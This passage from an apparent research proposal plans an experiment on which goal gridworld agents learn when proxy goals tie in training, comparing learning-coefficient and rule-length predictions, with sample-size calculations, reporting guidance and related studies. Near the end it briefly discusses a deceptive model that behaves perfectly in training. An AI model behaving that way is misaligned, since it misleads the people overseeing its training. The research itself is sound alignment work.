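As an example of a moderate effect, suppose the true shares of cheese-seekers are 31% and 50%. These figures come from Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, where they are the rounded mean scores on the original data and on Almost Equal, not shares of runs.

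For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size), the number of agents per group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ = 0.31, p₂ = 0.50 and p̄ is their average, 0.405. Here n counts agents, not episodes. The numbers are

n = [1.96 × 0.694 + 0.842 × 0.681]² / 0.19² = 3.74 / 0.0361 ≈ 103.6

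so each group needs 104 agents, and the four groups need 416. The design has two main comparisons, one for each gap. Testing each at the 2.5% level, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, raises the number to 126 per group.

A prediction of no change needs more care, because a non-significant result may only mean that the groups were too small. If two groups of 104 agents both have a share of 31%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 13 percentage points either way. This is enough to rule out a fall to below 1%, but not a real shift of 10 points. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 660 agents per group.

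These figures assume independent runs. Wang and Murfet's 100 networks per dataset were not fully independent, because they shared ten initialisations. If outcomes from the same initialisation have a correlation of 0.1, 100 such runs give about as much information as 53 independent ones. Each new agent should therefore have its own random seed.

### What to report

- Rule lengths in several languages, all chosen before training. Logical formulas, compressed Python programs and a language with "if and only if" would be a reasonable set. If the languages disagree about which change lengthens the rule, the result applies only to the languages that predicted it.
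- Codes based on the learner, in a separate table. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves that the regret of a prequential code is an upper bound on a description length for the weights, measured against the distribution of weights that the training algorithm itself produces. A code of this kind can't serve as an independent rule length.
- The LLC estimate for every example network, with the variation between chains and between networks, the sampler settings, and the results at several step sizes. The confidence interval for the change in the gap matters more than those for the individual LLCs.
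- Every seed, including agents that failed to learn, agents with mixed goals and the runs in the pilot study. Leaving out "unclear" agents could create a difference between groups, because one change might simply produce more of them.

### Studies from 2026 that cover part of the design

Wang and Murfet come closest to the first comparison, since they changed the LLC gap for bracket strings while both rules stayed the same length. In a follow-up, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) adapt Wang and Murfet's main tool, susceptibilities, to regret and apply it to a simple gridworld agent. They argue that the method reveals internal development that the agent's policy doesn't show. It might also help to find starting squares that shift the LLC gap, which would be quicker than trying many sets.

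Marty and colleagues made something like the second comparison when they varied the complexity of their watermark cue, but the losses were unequal and they did not measure LLCs. Their networks also moved gradually from one cue to another, although the theory predicted a sudden switch. This gradual shift is another reason to expect agents with mixed goals.

Brown and Young's study is the closest to the proposal in subject. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. During training, the goals "reach the red object" and "reach the cross" are equally successful and take about equally long to describe. They then tested each of 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects and running 100 episodes per pair. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose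 more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, so the preferences were fairly consistent.

Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, with crosses having the strongest effect and black the weakest. Rule length doesn't explain this, because naming a shape takes no more bits than naming a colour. The learning coefficient might explain it, but the paper did not estimate it. The paper attributes the pattern to salience, meaning how readily the network picks up a feature, in line with earlier work on convolutional networks. The proposed experiment has the same problem, since agents might favour "red" because red is easy to learn. The experimenter should therefore vary which colours and shapes define the cheese, and balance them across the groups.

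### How far the result would apply to large models

A result in agents this small could refute a general claim more easily than support one. If lengthening the cheese rule had no effect in a well-run experiment, that would rule out the claim that training favours the shorter goal in every network. But if the agents learned the goal that the LLC gap predicted, that would show only that the learning coefficient can predict a goal in one architecture and one game.

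Large language models acquire many concepts before anyone trains them to pursue goals, whereas a gridworld agent learns to recognise the cheese and to seek it at about the same time. This difference affects both theories. Hubinger's argument is about the length of a goal *given* a good world model, so the gridworld doesn't test it directly. A closer test would train the agents to predict what happens in the maze before rewarding them.

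Large models also go through several stages of training. Brown and Young found that reversing the order of two stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences when the two goals shared a feature. If this also holds for large models, neither the length of a goal nor its LLC at the end of training would be enough to predict which goal a model has.

Exact ties in performance are also probably rare outside toy environments. By the formula for the critical sample size, a proxy with higher regret can win only if its advantage in λ exceeds n/ln n times the difference in regret. After 10 million episodes, a regret difference of 0.001 would require an advantage of about 620 in λ. The tie-breaking effect that this experiment isolates would then matter only for goals that training hardly distinguishes. These would include the goal of a deceptive model that behaves perfectly in training,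 but might not include a crude proxy that sometimes loses reward.

Repeating the experiment with networks of several sizes would show whether the effect grows or shrinks with scale, but the computation needed for the measurements limits how far this can go. In one of Wang and Murfet's experiments on a language model with 3 million weights, measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. They expect this ratio to fall for larger models, and they acknowledge that the link between such measurements and safety needs further study.
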